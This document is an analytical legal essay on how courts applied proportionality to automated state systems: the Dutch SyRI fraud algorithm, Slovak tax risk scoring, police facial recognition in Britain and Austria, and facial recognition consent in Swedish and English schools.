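The intervention teams carried out 160 projects between 2008 and 2014. Of these, 22 used SyRI or its precursors, nearly always to check addresses in a particular neighbourhood. Five more projects followed under the new law, including in Rotterdam, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that four local authorities used the system. At the hearing, the government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

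Very little is known about what the projects achieved. The organisations that sued said the projects had produced no results, and the judgment contains no count of frauds found or money recovered. The government gave figures for the size of the problem: €153 million in social security fraud, between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud, and €135 million in damage to society. Losses of that size explain why a state would want a system like SyRI, but the figures don't measure how well it works.

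### Why the law failed

Four civil society organisations brought the case, with support from the trade union federation FNV. Two authors and columnists also sued as individuals, but the judges dismissed their claims because they had not shown a concrete link between their own lives and the data in SyRI. They would have had difficulty showing one, since the law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data.

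The government won the first part of the argument. The judges agreed that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, because social security depends on public money and public support, and that the state should use new technology for it. They also accepted that there was a "pressing social need", which the European Court of Human Rights requires for an interference with private life. The claimants argued that the state could check applications more strictly at the start, but the court said they had not presented enough facts to show that this would make SyRI unnecessary.

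The judges still had to decide whether there was a "fair balance" between the benefit to society and the intrusion, which corresponds to the balancing step. They needed to know how serious the intrusion was, but the government kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to them. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The judges assumed in the government's favour that SyRI did not yet use deep learning or data mining. They added that the law allowed both, and like Germany's Constitutional Court they considered what the statute permitted as well as what officials were doing.

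The secrecy made it hard for people to defend themselves against a risk report, because they might not know it existed and could not find out what had triggered it. It also meant that nobody could tell whether the model disadvantaged people with low incomes or an immigration background. Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned the court in a brief about the threat to the poorest in society, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The judges found that there was a risk of discrimination, though not that SyRI actually discriminated, and that the law gave them no way to assess whether the government had dealt with that risk. The human check in the fourth stage did not help, because how the analysts made their selection was also secret.

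The supervision also had a gap, because no independent party looked beforehand at everything a project would combine. Each participating body decided only whether the project needed that body's files. The steering group could not fill this gap, because its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The government had carried out an impact assessment for the law as a whole but not for any of the individual projects, although there had been only five.

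The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, but it left in place the general rule that lets these bodies exchange data to fight fraud. It did not require the government to publish the risk model. The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model, "or at least" to the lack of compensating legal safeguards. A new law could therefore keep the indicators secret if, for example, an independent body tested them before each project and people could challenge a report before that body. This seems a reasonable answer to the worry that publishing the indicators would help fraudsters, since a confidential inspection would not reveal them.

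### The Slovak cash register ruling

Slovakia's Constitutional Court (Ústavný súd) dealt with a similar system the following year and discussed safeguards in more detail. Under a law on cash registers, Slovak businesses send their receipts in real time to eKasa, the tax administration's central database. Husovec (2021), in *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making*, explains that the administration combined the receipts with other data to produce lists of risky companies, which inspectors used to decide whom to check first. According to the University of Antwerp's commentary, the software is AIS-R, a machine-learning model that predicts the risk of VAT fraud.

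Thirty-three members of parliament challenged parts of the law. The court's ruling of 10 November 2021, *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (2021), allowed the state to collect receipts together with the seller's tax number, because this helped fight tax evasion. It struck down the transmission of a "unique identifier" that buyers could give at the till. The government argued that the identifier was voluntary and not personal data, but the data protection office could not see how it would help catch sellers who hid their takings. The court found no legitimate purpose for sending it to the tax administration, so the measure failed at the first step of the proportionality test, which is rare.

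The risk scoring had a different defect. The cash register law did not mention it, and managers in the tax administration had simply introduced it. The court held that scoring people using data collected from everyone interferes with their informational self-determination, even if nothing happens to them afterwards, and that only parliament can authorise this. It made no difference that an official still decided whether to inspect. The judges expected officials to often rely on the score without questioning it enough. They had no details of how the software worked and did not need any, because without a legal basis the scoring was unlawful however well it worked.

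SyRI had the explicit statute that the Slovak system lacked, but it would have failed most of the conditions that the Slovak court set for a future law. The first condition is transparency. People must be able to find out, through a public register or a notice, that an automated system assesses them, how far the assessment goes and what effect it has. An authority that buys its software cannot withhold the necessary information by citing the supplier's trade secrets. The court also rejected other reasons for keeping impact assessments from the public, including copyright, which it thought would not ordinarily protect such a document.

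The second condition is protection for the individual, for instance through an appeal, correction of the data or criteria, an explanation of the system's logic, or human review. The court left the choice to parliament because the right remedy depends on the system and its risks. The third condition is collective supervision before and after the system goes into use. Independent institutions, auditors, researchers or civil society groups should examine error rates and samples of decisions, and officials have to know the system's blind spots. If an authority cannot correct errors quickly or explain a discriminatory effect, a court or another state body must be able to order changes and, as a last resort, switch the system off. The judges reasoned that individuals should not have to correct systematic faults in public administration by fighting their own cases.

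Parliament was slow to respond. Jančát (2025), in *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States*, still found no Slovak legal basis for fully automated administrative decisions and described the legislature as passive. A new act on sales records, *Zákon o evidencii tržieb a o zmene a doplnení niektorých zákonov* (Národná rada Slovenskej republiky, 2025), has governed eKasa since 1 January 2026. Under the 2021 ruling, the tax administration may use the receipts for risk scoring only if a statute expressly allows it and provides the safeguards.

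### Why a slower method rarely counts as an alternative

Neither system failed at the necessity step, which tests whether a less intrusive measure would work equally well. This is typical of automated systems. Suppose a district has 5,000 households and a clerk needs two hours to collect and compare one household's records from several agencies. Checking the whole district would take 10,000 hours, about a year's work for six full-time clerks, while software could finish overnight. If the city can pay for only one clerk, most of the district goes unchecked. The manual method then finds less fraud, so it does not work equally well, and the software passes the necessity step.

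The comparison is also odd because a clerk who reads 5,000 files intrudes on those households at least as much as a program that matches codes. Manual work protects people because it is slow, as with the police files in Hesse, but its slowness also makes it less effective. A court that takes the wording of the necessity step literally can therefore almost never prefer the slower method, however much privacy it preserves.

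The necessity test can still limit a system when the alternative is also automated. The Dutch government cited earlier judgments in which courts had approved file linking for benefit checks. The Hague court replied that those cases involved a limited set of data and risk profiles with objective grounds. Comparing two registers is as fast as using SyRI and far less intrusive, so the government would have to show what the other categories of data added. The SyRI law did not require anyone to show this for a project as a whole. The court dealt with the omission under fair balance, but it could equally have found that the state had not demonstrated necessity.

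In most cases, then, efficiency is one of the factors weighed at the balancing step. The Slovak judges limited its weight there, saying that the state may not automate everything that is technically possible and useful merely because this saves public money. In another case, about a restriction on the right to do business, the same court (2021) held that the state cannot make up for its inefficiency in collecting taxes by restricting fundamental rights. It should build a competent tax administration instead. That principle is attractive but hard to apply to risk scoring, since choosing inspections well is part of being a competent tax administration. It applies better to measures that, because checking people is cheap, shift the burden onto those who have done nothing wrong.

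### What evidence of benefit a court should require

If balancing decides the case, it matters a lot how well the state must prove the benefit. The Hague court required little proof. It read European Court of Human Rights case law as not requiring the state to establish a system's effectiveness beforehand, and was satisfied that SyRI was not unsuitable. This is defensible for a new system, because nobody can produce results before the first use. But by 2020 the Dutch government had years of experience with SyRI and its precursors, and the court could have asked for the outcomes of every risk report, which the law obliged participating bodies to report to the minister.

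In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) derive a stricter rule from the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 judgment on privacy. Under this rule, if an AI application's benefit depends on an inference about a person, that benefit counts in the proportionality test only as far as the institution has substantiated the inference. The person affected does not have to disprove it. The University of Antwerp's commentary on eKasa likewise argues that the legislature should have to prove that tax algorithms do more good than harm, instead of expecting citizens to trust that they do.

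A fraud detection system treats a mismatch in the files as a sign of wrongdoing. SyRI gave more points for rarer indicators, but rare circumstances are not necessarily dishonest. Two registers may disagree because someone moved house last month or a clerk made a typing error. The share of hits that turn out to be mismatches is therefore poor evidence of how well the system detects fraud. Investigators would have to confirm that people received money they were not entitled to, and ideally these cases would be counted only after any appeals are over.

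Evaluating a fraud detection system also requires a comparison group. Suppose investigators open 100 files that the system has flagged and 100 chosen at random from the same district, without knowing which are which. They confirm wrongful payments in 12 of the flagged files and 4 of the others. The system has added 8 cases per 100 investigations, but 88 of the flagged households were investigated without a confirmed wrongful payment. If a simple comparison of two registers finds 10 cases per 100, the remaining data categories have added only 2. The random files also reveal some of the fraud that the system misses, which feedback on risk reports alone cannot do. Similarly, a system used only in poor districts cannot show that fraud is more common there.

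Mukundan and colleagues point out that a randomised trial supports a claim about a particular intervention, outcome and setting, so a success in Rotterdam would not automatically carry over to a small town. A trial that shows inspectors closing more files per month proves that they save time, but not that they select the right people. A court could reasonably allow a pilot in a few districts on plausible grounds, if the law sets an end date and requires the state to publish the results. The state should need more than plausible grounds to extend the system.

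### Alexy's weight formula

Some legal theorists have tried to make explicit how intrusion, benefit and evidence combine. The best-known attempt comes from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, in *On Balancing and Subsumption*. Lawyers can write down the application of a rule to a case as a logical deduction, and Alexy wanted a comparable scheme for weighing two principles, which works by arithmetic. In slightly simplified notation, his weight formula is:

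W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The first set of factors belongs to the right and the second to the public aim:

- I₁ is the intensity of the interference with the right. I₂ is the importance of the benefit, or in other words how badly the aim would suffer without the measure. Each can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).
- A₁ and A₂ are the abstract weights of the two principles, meaning their importance apart from the case at hand. They use the same scale and drop out if they are equal.
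- R₁ and R₂ stand for the reliability of the evidence on each side. Reliable evidence counts as 1, plausible evidence as ½, and an assumption that is merely not evidently false as ¼.

If W is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate, but if W is below 1, the measure may go ahead. The values double at each level because Alexy assumes that a right carries more and more weight the deeper the interference goes.

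A fraud detection system that secretly links many kinds of data is a serious intrusion (4). Its benefit is moderate (2), and the evidence for that benefit is weak (½). With all the other factors at 1, W is 4 ÷ (2 × ½) = 4, so the system clearly fails. The table shows what happens if the government improves it.

| Version of the system | Weight of the right | Weight of the benefit | W |
|---|---|---|---|
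| As introduced | 4 | 2 × ½ = 1 | 4 |
| With safeguards that halve the intrusion | 2 | 2 × ½ = 1 | 2 |
| With solid proof of the benefit | 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
| With both | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 |

Neither improvement is enough alone. Better evidence cannot justify a serious intrusion for a moderate benefit, because the reliability factor never rises above 1. Both improvements together produce a tie, which Alexy leaves to the legislature, so the system could go ahead. A court could also decide the other way. In the business case mentioned above, the Slovak judges applied the maxim *in dubio pro libertate* ("when in doubt, for liberty") and struck down the restriction.

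These numbers are only an illustration, and neither the Dutch nor the Slovak court made such a calculation. Alexy also meant his theory as a reconstruction of what Germany's Constitutional Court does, but according to *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality*, it is only partly accurate and does not fit the decisions in which that court finds a statute unconstitutional. Gorzoni, in *Structuring balancing within rational standards*, uses a data screening case to examine whether the formula can give balancing a rational structure.

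The SyRI case exposes a weakness in the formula. Because the government kept the model secret, the claimants could not prove how serious the intrusion was. Entering ½ for the reliability of their evidence would cut W from 4 to 2, so the state would benefit from its own secrecy. The Hague court instead counted the missing information against the government. The formula needs a similar rule that counts uncertainty against the party that could have resolved it.

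### Whether liberty and efficiency share a scale

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had a more basic objection to balancing. According to Alexy's summary in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, Habermas considered balancing irrational and a danger to rights, which lose their binding force once a court may weigh them against policy goals. Habermas also thought that a judge who weighs can say only that one result seems preferable to another, not that it is right or wrong. In a related criticism, the Greek legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis argued in 2009 that proportionality assumes a common measure for values that have none, and that its appearance of neutrality hides the moral questions a court should be arguing about. For example, there is no common unit for comparing euros recovered with privacy lost.

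Alexy answers that balancing has a rational structure, which he calls the Law of Balancing. Under this law, the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. A judge only has to assess how serious the harm to each side is from the standpoint of the constitution, without converting privacy into euros, and people can give reasons for such assessments. In Alexy's standard example, a duty to print health warnings on tobacco packets interferes only slightly with the manufacturers' freedom, while the health risks of smoking are grave, and hardly anyone would seriously claim the reverse.

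Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, uses social importance as the common measure and compares only marginal benefits and harms. A court should therefore compare how important it is to society to find the additional fraud that SyRI detects beyond a milder alternative with how important it is to prevent the additional harm, rather than ask whether the welfare state matters more than privacy. In the example with the 100 files, the court would weigh 2 extra cases instead of 12. This makes the question easier to answer, although someone still has to judge how much those 2 cases matter.

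The two replies defend balancing better than they defend the arithmetic. People can often agree that one intrusion is serious and another light, but nothing shows that a serious intrusion equals exactly two moderate ones, and the verdict in the table depends on that ratio. *Una vez más* criticises the formula for turning the laws of balancing into instructions about which side to prefer, when they only limit a decision-maker's discretion. Using numbers can also hide who made the choice. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) stresses that selecting metrics, adding up risks to rights and setting an acceptable level of risk are all value judgments that need democratic legitimacy. The same applies to the scoring questionnaires that some governments use. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*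 attributes to the German judge Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde the related complaint that proportionality takes such judgments away from parliament and turns constitutional judges into kings.

Part of Tsakyrakis's objection still holds. The government ran SyRI only in poor districts, and the claimants argued that this stigmatised everyone who lived there, including those without a risk report. If it is wrong to treat people as suspects because of their address, then recovering more money does not justify it, and the two should not be weighed against each other. But the Hague judges said that using SyRI in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate, and they treated bias as a risk that insight into the model and better safeguards could control.

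## Police facial recognition in Britain and Austria

Unlike SyRI, which examined households without telling them, British police scan faces openly, beside signs and marked vans, but they have no interest in nearly all the people they scan. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found this proportionate on two occasions in Cardiff but still unlawful, because the rules left too much to individual officers' discretion. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), High Court judges Holgate and Farbey approved the London force's newer rules, but nobody had asked them whether its use of the cameras was proportionate. In Austria, the outcome of a case about a photograph from a protest depended on whether the police had a proper legal basis for using facial recognition at all.

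### From the camera to the officer

Before a deployment, officers compile a watchlist of people they are looking for, often from custody photographs. Software converts measurements of each face into a set of numbers called a biometric template. Cameras on a van or a post then film the street. The software isolates each passing face, makes a template of it and compares that template with those from the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a preset match threshold triggers an alert.

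The police choose the threshold. A lower one catches more wanted people, but it also leads officers to stop more people who merely look like someone on the list. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) used 0.6 until June 2024 and has used 0.64 since late July 2024.

After an alert, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. Under the Met's policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest or a search, though officers are generally expected to speak to the person. Without an alert, the software immediately deletes the template and blurs the face on the operator's screen. The Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and the ordinary video footage within 31 days.

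### The five grounds in Bridges

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained about two deployments by South Wales Police. On 21 December 2017 a van stood for eight hours in Queen Street, a shopping street in Cardiff, with just over 900 entries on its watchlists, including every crime suspect in the force's area. The software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police arrested two people. On 27 March 2018 the cameras covered the entrance to a defence exhibition. They picked out one person, who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier, and the police made no arrests. Bridges was on none of the lists, and no officer spoke to him.

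He lost in the lower court and appealed on five grounds.

| Ground | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law" | Succeeded | No clear rules on who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go |
| The interference was disproportionate | Failed | The benefits were potentially great and the effect on Bridges was minor |
| The data protection impact assessment was inadequate | Succeeded | The force had assumed that it was not infringing the right to private life |
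| The lower court should have ruled on the force's data policy document | Failed | The duty to have one came into force after both deployments |
| The force breached its equality duty | Succeeded | It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex |

On the first ground, the judges did not object to listing suspects or people with outstanding warrants. But the force could also add anyone "where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anybody, and its documents contained no criteria for choosing a location.

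On the second ground, Bridges disputed only the balancing step. The Court of Appeal upheld the lower court's view that the police had acted openly, for a limited time and in a small area, to find particular people, and that the software had discarded Bridges's data almost instantly. The force had therefore used an ill-defined power with moderation, which the judges counted in its favour when they weighed the two deployments but not when they examined the rules. Hesse's police made a similar argument about hessenDATA, but Germany's Constitutional Court gave it no weight because it judges severity by what a statute permits.

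The equality ground showed that deleting data to protect privacy can make bias harder to detect. A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and saw no sign of bias. But the software had deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert, so nobody knew how many women or Black people had walked past, and without those totals the error rates meant little. The manufacturer also would not disclose its training data. The judges held that the force still had to satisfy itself about bias, and that having an officer check each alert was not enough, partly because people also misidentify strangers.

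A test outside live operations avoids the problem. The Met commissioned one from the National Physical Laboratory, which ran footage from real deployments through the software in 2023. According to the Met's evidence, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences by race or gender.

Bridges won a declaration that the use had been unlawful, and South Wales Police did not appeal.

### The stop at London Bridge

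Shaun Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people in London away from violence. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the Met's cameras matched him with his brother, whom a court wanted for breaching bail after allegedly inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. The officers doubted the match, but they still questioned Thompson and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. A picture of his passport on his phone helped to settle the matter. Human review worked here in that the officers suspected a mistake, but Thompson had to clear it up.

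He went to court together with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Met had already decided to review its rules. It replaced them on 11 September 2024 and later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement to end the part of the claim that concerned the old ones. The judgment of 21 April 2026 deals only with the new policy, which allows live facial recognition for three purposes:

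- **Hotspots.** The police may look for missing persons where they are likely to be, or for suspects in small areas where crime, or the rise in crime, is in the top quarter for the local police district. To find these areas, the Met lays a fixed grid of hexagons over London, each 400 metres across, and scores them by the number, harm and frequency of crimes.
- **Protective security.** This covers critical infrastructure, such as Heathrow Airport, and public events where intelligence points to a threat, such as the Notting Hill Carnival.
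- **Specific intelligence.** The police may use the cameras where they have information that a person eligible for a watchlist is likely to be.

The purpose of a deployment determines who may be on the watchlist. In a crime hotspot, the list may include people suspected of offences common there, as well as suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and certain offenders under supervision. A senior officer must authorise each deployment, and must refuse if a less intrusive method would achieve the objective or if the deployment would not strike a fair balance.

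The claimants objected that officers could also identify hotspots from "operational experience", which they thought amounted to a hunch. Holgate and Farbey read the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge, used to decide whether an area belongs in the top quarter. The claimants also argued that nothing stopped the police from looking in north-east London for someone who lived and offended in the south-west. The judges replied that the offence types connect many of the names to the place, and that the policy's purposes and proportionality check constrain the rest.

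They added that extra names make no difference to innocent passers-by, provided the list can locate somebody. This is hard to reconcile with evidence in their own judgment that longer lists produce more false alerts, since each added name is another person whom a passer-by might resemble. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, at a threshold of 0.6, one face in 60,000 triggered a false alert with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one in 6,000 did with a list of 10,000.

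### Clear rules and proportionate use

English courts ask whether an interference has a clear enough legal basis before they ask whether it is proportionate. The rules must be public, people must be able to foresee roughly when the police will use the power, and, above all, the decision must not depend on an officer's whim. A decision can meet this test without being a good one. For example, a rule that the police must scan every passenger at every Underground station, every day, for people with unpaid parking fines would be clear but grossly disproportionate. If an officer with no rules to follow set up one camera for an hour to catch a murderer, that would be proportionate but arbitrary. Bridges's case resembled this second example.

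Thompson and Carlo challenged only the clarity of the policy, and their lawyer confirmed that they raised no issue of proportionality. Their main evidence was a set of reports by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, who calculated that the hotspot rule allowed cameras in 85% of London, or 62% if only roads counted. The Met's own model showed that hotspots covered 25% of London and that the Met could actually place cameras in 7.6%. Because the challenge was limited to clarity, the judges refused to admit Utley's reports, reasoning that the size of the area a policy covers does not show whether the policy is clear or arbitrary. They were right about clarity, but in a case about necessity or balancing, the difference between 62% and 7.6% could have mattered a great deal.

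William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing on the legal blog Inforrm, lists what the narrow challenge left open. The court did not decide whether the Met's use of the technology is necessary. It heard only a faint argument that the Met places cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live, which could happen even if the software treats all faces alike. It noticed that the Met seemed to have used identical watchlists in different places, but regarded this as a question about how officers apply the policy. It also declined to speculate about permanent cameras.

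Thompson intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for it.

### What the number of people does to the balance

South Wales Police may have scanned 500,000 faces over its roughly 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018. The Met scanned 1,707,194 in 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, according to a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case. That is about 13,100 faces per deployment. The average watchlist had 15,537 names, and a typical deployment located about nine of them. The Met also tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, for six months. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed them and the police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people.

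Whether 2,700 scans are too many for one arrest depends on whether the effects on each person scanned can be added together. Bridges's lawyer wanted the judges to count everyone who had walked past the cameras. The Court of Appeal refused, holding that an effect with very little weight does not become weightier because other people experience it too, and that balancing is not a matter of "simple multiplication". This reasoning has some merit. If a million people each lose a second, they lose almost twelve days in total, but none of them suffers anything close to what a person suffers in twelve days in a cell.

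However, the method weighs the benefit of a whole deployment against the harm to a single passer-by, which has an odd result. If the police double the number of cameras, they may make twice as many arrests while the effect on any one passer-by stays the same, so adding cameras improves the balance. But the judges accepted that a court may have to consider everyone affected when the challenge is to a general measure, such as a policy. The Met's 2024 policy is a general measure, and under it officers must treat a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people's rights it affects. A court hearing a proportionality challenge to the policy would have good reason to consider how many people are affected.

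Some harms do add up, and mistaken alerts are the easiest to count. At the laboratory's rate for a list of 10,000, scanning 1.7 million faces would produce about 285 false alerts. From January to early September 2024, the Met had only one false alert for every 33,435 faces, or about 50 for 1.7 million. After the new policy took effect, none of its 453 alerts up to the end of 2024 was false, and it recorded 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. The higher threshold probably helped, though it also meant missing more of the people on the list. Officers caught four of the 12 errors before any contact with the person, but not the other eight.

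The effect on protest also grows with the number of people deterred. Carlo stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation after the Met announced that it would use the cameras there. One absent campaigner hardly changes a demonstration, but if a tenth of the crowd stays away for the same reason, the protest is smaller for everyone who attends. The Equality and Human Rights Commission accepts that the police can use the technology responsibly, but wants a stronger justification for using it at protests.

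Permanent cameras would change the proportionality assessment even for a court that looks at one person at a time. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that the Met planned to start using them on Oxford Street in December 2026. A shop assistant who passed working cameras twice a day on 230 days a year would have her face scanned 460 times a year. The Cardiff deployments were proportionate partly because they were short and covered a small area, and neither would be true of the scanning she faced.

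### Reasons to expand and reasons to stop

The police value the technology because it finds wanted people faster than officers with photographs could. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail unless the police are allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Rowley is also working with a tight budget. The Met denies that it chooses locations simply because they are crowded. It has used the cameras at a shopping centre where 97 faces a minute went past and at a hotspot in Thornton Heath where about nine a minute did.

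One of the Croydon arrests led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender, the kind of result that supports the police's case. The total of 173 arrests is weaker evidence, because the arrests vary greatly in importance and the police would probably have found some of these people at home. A fair count of the efficiency gain would include only the arrests that the police would otherwise have made much later or not at all.

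Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using facial recognition until Parliament has legislated. It points to racial bias and wrongful stops, but its basic objection is that the police treat everyone they scan as a suspect until a computer clears them, which better software would not change. Signs and advance notices do little for self-determination, because a person who has to cross the street to get to work cannot really decline, and Carlo told the court that she had seen officers stop people for covering their faces. The strongest reply is that the check lasts a moment and leaves no template behind, which is persuasive when the police use a van occasionally but less so when the cameras are permanent.

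### A planned statute and a new use

No Act of Parliament specifically governs police use of live facial recognition. The police rely on their common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, on data protection and equality law, and on their own published policies, and both courts accepted that such rules need not be statutory. The government now wants to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, which would apply in England and Wales. Businesses would have a separate code. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog for current and future technologies. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards. Digital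 rights groups had already sent the Home Office a list of what they consider the minimum protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

The Home Office is extending the technology to administrative immigration enforcement. The Met's policy already covers immigration offences, but administrative enforcement does not depend on a crime. Its aim therefore carries less weight than catching a violent offender, while passers-by undergo the same scan. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes the department's safeguards and the objections. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, warns that errors in official records could cause the system to flag the wrong people.

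This mistake differs from the one at London Bridge. If a record wrongly shows that a woman has no right to stay, the camera still identifies her correctly, and the officer who compares the two pictures will confirm the match. Raising the match threshold would not help her either. She needs someone to check the record before her face goes on the watchlist, and a quick way to have it corrected afterwards.

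### The Vienna protest photograph

Austrian police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023. They later compared the picture with a central database of more than 600,000 faces and found a match. They opened a criminal investigation, which ended without any finding of wrongdoing. The man learned of the search only because he asked what data the police held on him.

The digital rights organisation that filed his complaint describes the result in epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, published on 30 July 2026. The police had relied on section 75 of the Security Police Act, which permits them to compare identification data in general terms. The legislature wrote it for fingerprint records, and it contains no explicit rules on facial recognition. By this account, the authority found the search unlawful on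 two grounds, both from EU Directive 2016/680 on data processing by law enforcement:

- Article 8 requires national law to specify the objectives of the processing, the personal data concerned and the purposes. Section 75 was too general for this.
- Article 11, on automated decisions, requires the authorising law itself to provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The police pointed to their internal technical and organisational measures, but these were not part of the law.

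The decision therefore rests on the missing legal basis rather than on a weighing of this particular search. The Slovak ruling on tax risk scores was similar. epicenter.works concludes that every facial comparison since 2020 that relied on section 75 alone was also unlawful. The authority's reasoning supports that conclusion, although the complaint concerned only one man.

The Austrian requirement is stricter than the English one. The High Court accepted detailed safeguards that the Met had written and could change, whereas the Austrian authority wanted them in legislation. If the Met had been held to the Austrian standard, its policy would probably have failed, however clear it was. A statute like the one planned for England and Wales could meet that standard.

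A search after the event also intrudes in a different way, because its purpose is to identify an unknown person. A London pedestrian who matches nobody remains anonymous, but the Viennese police searched more than 600,000 stored faces to identify one man. This let the state establish who had been at a demonstration, which is what the judges in the German census case had feared. In another Austrian case, a man spent two months in prison after facial recognition software wrongly identified him as the head of a criminal organisation. Even if Austria's parliament passes a precise law, the police will still have to show that the offence is serious enough to justify identifying a protester.

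## Face recognition in schools, workplaces and shops

Police in London and Vienna used face recognition to look for suspects, whereas schools use it to take the register faster and employers use it to record when staff arrive. In these settings the gain in efficiency is mostly time or money, and the people scanned depend on whoever installed the camera. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless one of its exceptions applies, and the UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. One exception is explicit consent, which a school in northern Sweden believed it had obtained.

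### The register in Skellefteå

For three weeks, a camera at Anderstorp upper secondary school in Skellefteå filmed the pupils of one class as they entered their classroom. Software compared each face with earlier pictures and recorded who was present. Only 22 pupils took part. Their guardians had given explicit consent, anyone who preferred the old register could keep it, and the data stayed on an offline computer in a locked cupboard.

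This small and fairly careful trial led to Sweden's first fine under the GDPR, which makes no exception for pilot projects. In *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), Datainspektionen, the national data protection authority, ordered the municipality's school board to pay 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) and warned that further use would probably be unlawful too.

The authority accepted that the families had agreed, but did not consider their consent free. Pupils depend on the school for their grades, student finance and chances of further study or a job. Under the GDPR's explanatory recitals, consent should not count where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, particularly if one is a public authority. A government inquiry had thought consent could be enough for school photographs, but the authority distinguished these from the attendance register. A pupil has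 little to lose by staying out of the yearbook, whereas the school imposes attendance checks, and Swedish schools report unexcused absence to the agency that pays student finance. The school appealed, but the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm agreed in June 2021 that the consent was not voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

The board had expected face recognition to save 17,280 hours a year at this one school, because it said that calling the register took ten minutes of every lesson. That is ten minutes in each of almost 104,000 lessons. Forrester's *A Lesson On Facial Recognition, Privacy, And GDPR From The Far North* cites the technology company that ran the pilot for the same number, but as the total time teachers spent on attendance. The board therefore assumed that the new system would take up no staff time, although it had warned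 in its own papers that a headscarf or a blocked view could make identification fail. Ten minutes is also a long time to call 22 names. If teachers needed only two, the system could save at most about 3,500 hours.

### What makes consent free

Under the GDPR, consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must give it through a statement or other clear action. Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has about 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18, did not meet the last requirement when it introduced face recognition in its canteen in March 2023 to replace the fingerprint readers it had used since 2016. It sent parents a letter with a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part, and until November it treated an unreturned slip as consent.

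*Reprimand* (2024), issued by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, states that a parent's failure to return a slip does not count as consent. It also found that most of the pupils were old enough to decide for themselves, so the school should have asked them instead of their parents. A fifteen-year-old who disliked the scanner had to rely on a parent to read the letter and opt them out. The school had not asked its data protection officer for advice or consulted parents and pupils.

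The school's formal breach was starting without a written impact assessment. The ICO neither fined the school nor told it to stop. By then the school had completed an assessment and asked the pupils themselves to opt in, which the ICO welcomed. The ICO also made non-binding recommendations, including that the school consider more thoroughly whether its cashless catering was necessary and proportionate. The ICO's *Facial recognition technology in schools* describes an earlier case of the problem, in which a Scottish council used a similar canteen system in nine schools, with 2,569 pupils, in 2021.

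Consent could make face recognition acceptable in the Essex school but not in the Skellefteå one, although pupils depend on their school equally in both places. One regulator may simply be stricter than the other, but the two uses also differ. The Essex school used face recognition for canteen payments, and canteen staff learn nothing that matters to them from how a pupil pays. The Skellefteå school used it to take the register, which is a check on the pupil, so a family that refuses the camera may worry that the school will wonder why.

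Consent in a canteen is free only if pupils who refuse get the same lunch at the same price and in about the same time. If refusing means queuing ten minutes longer, many will accept the scanner to avoid the wait, and their signed consent forms will be poor evidence of what they want. Skellefteå did offer an equal alternative, because using the old register put pupils at no disadvantage. An equal alternative is therefore necessary for free consent but not always sufficient, since pupils still depend on the school.

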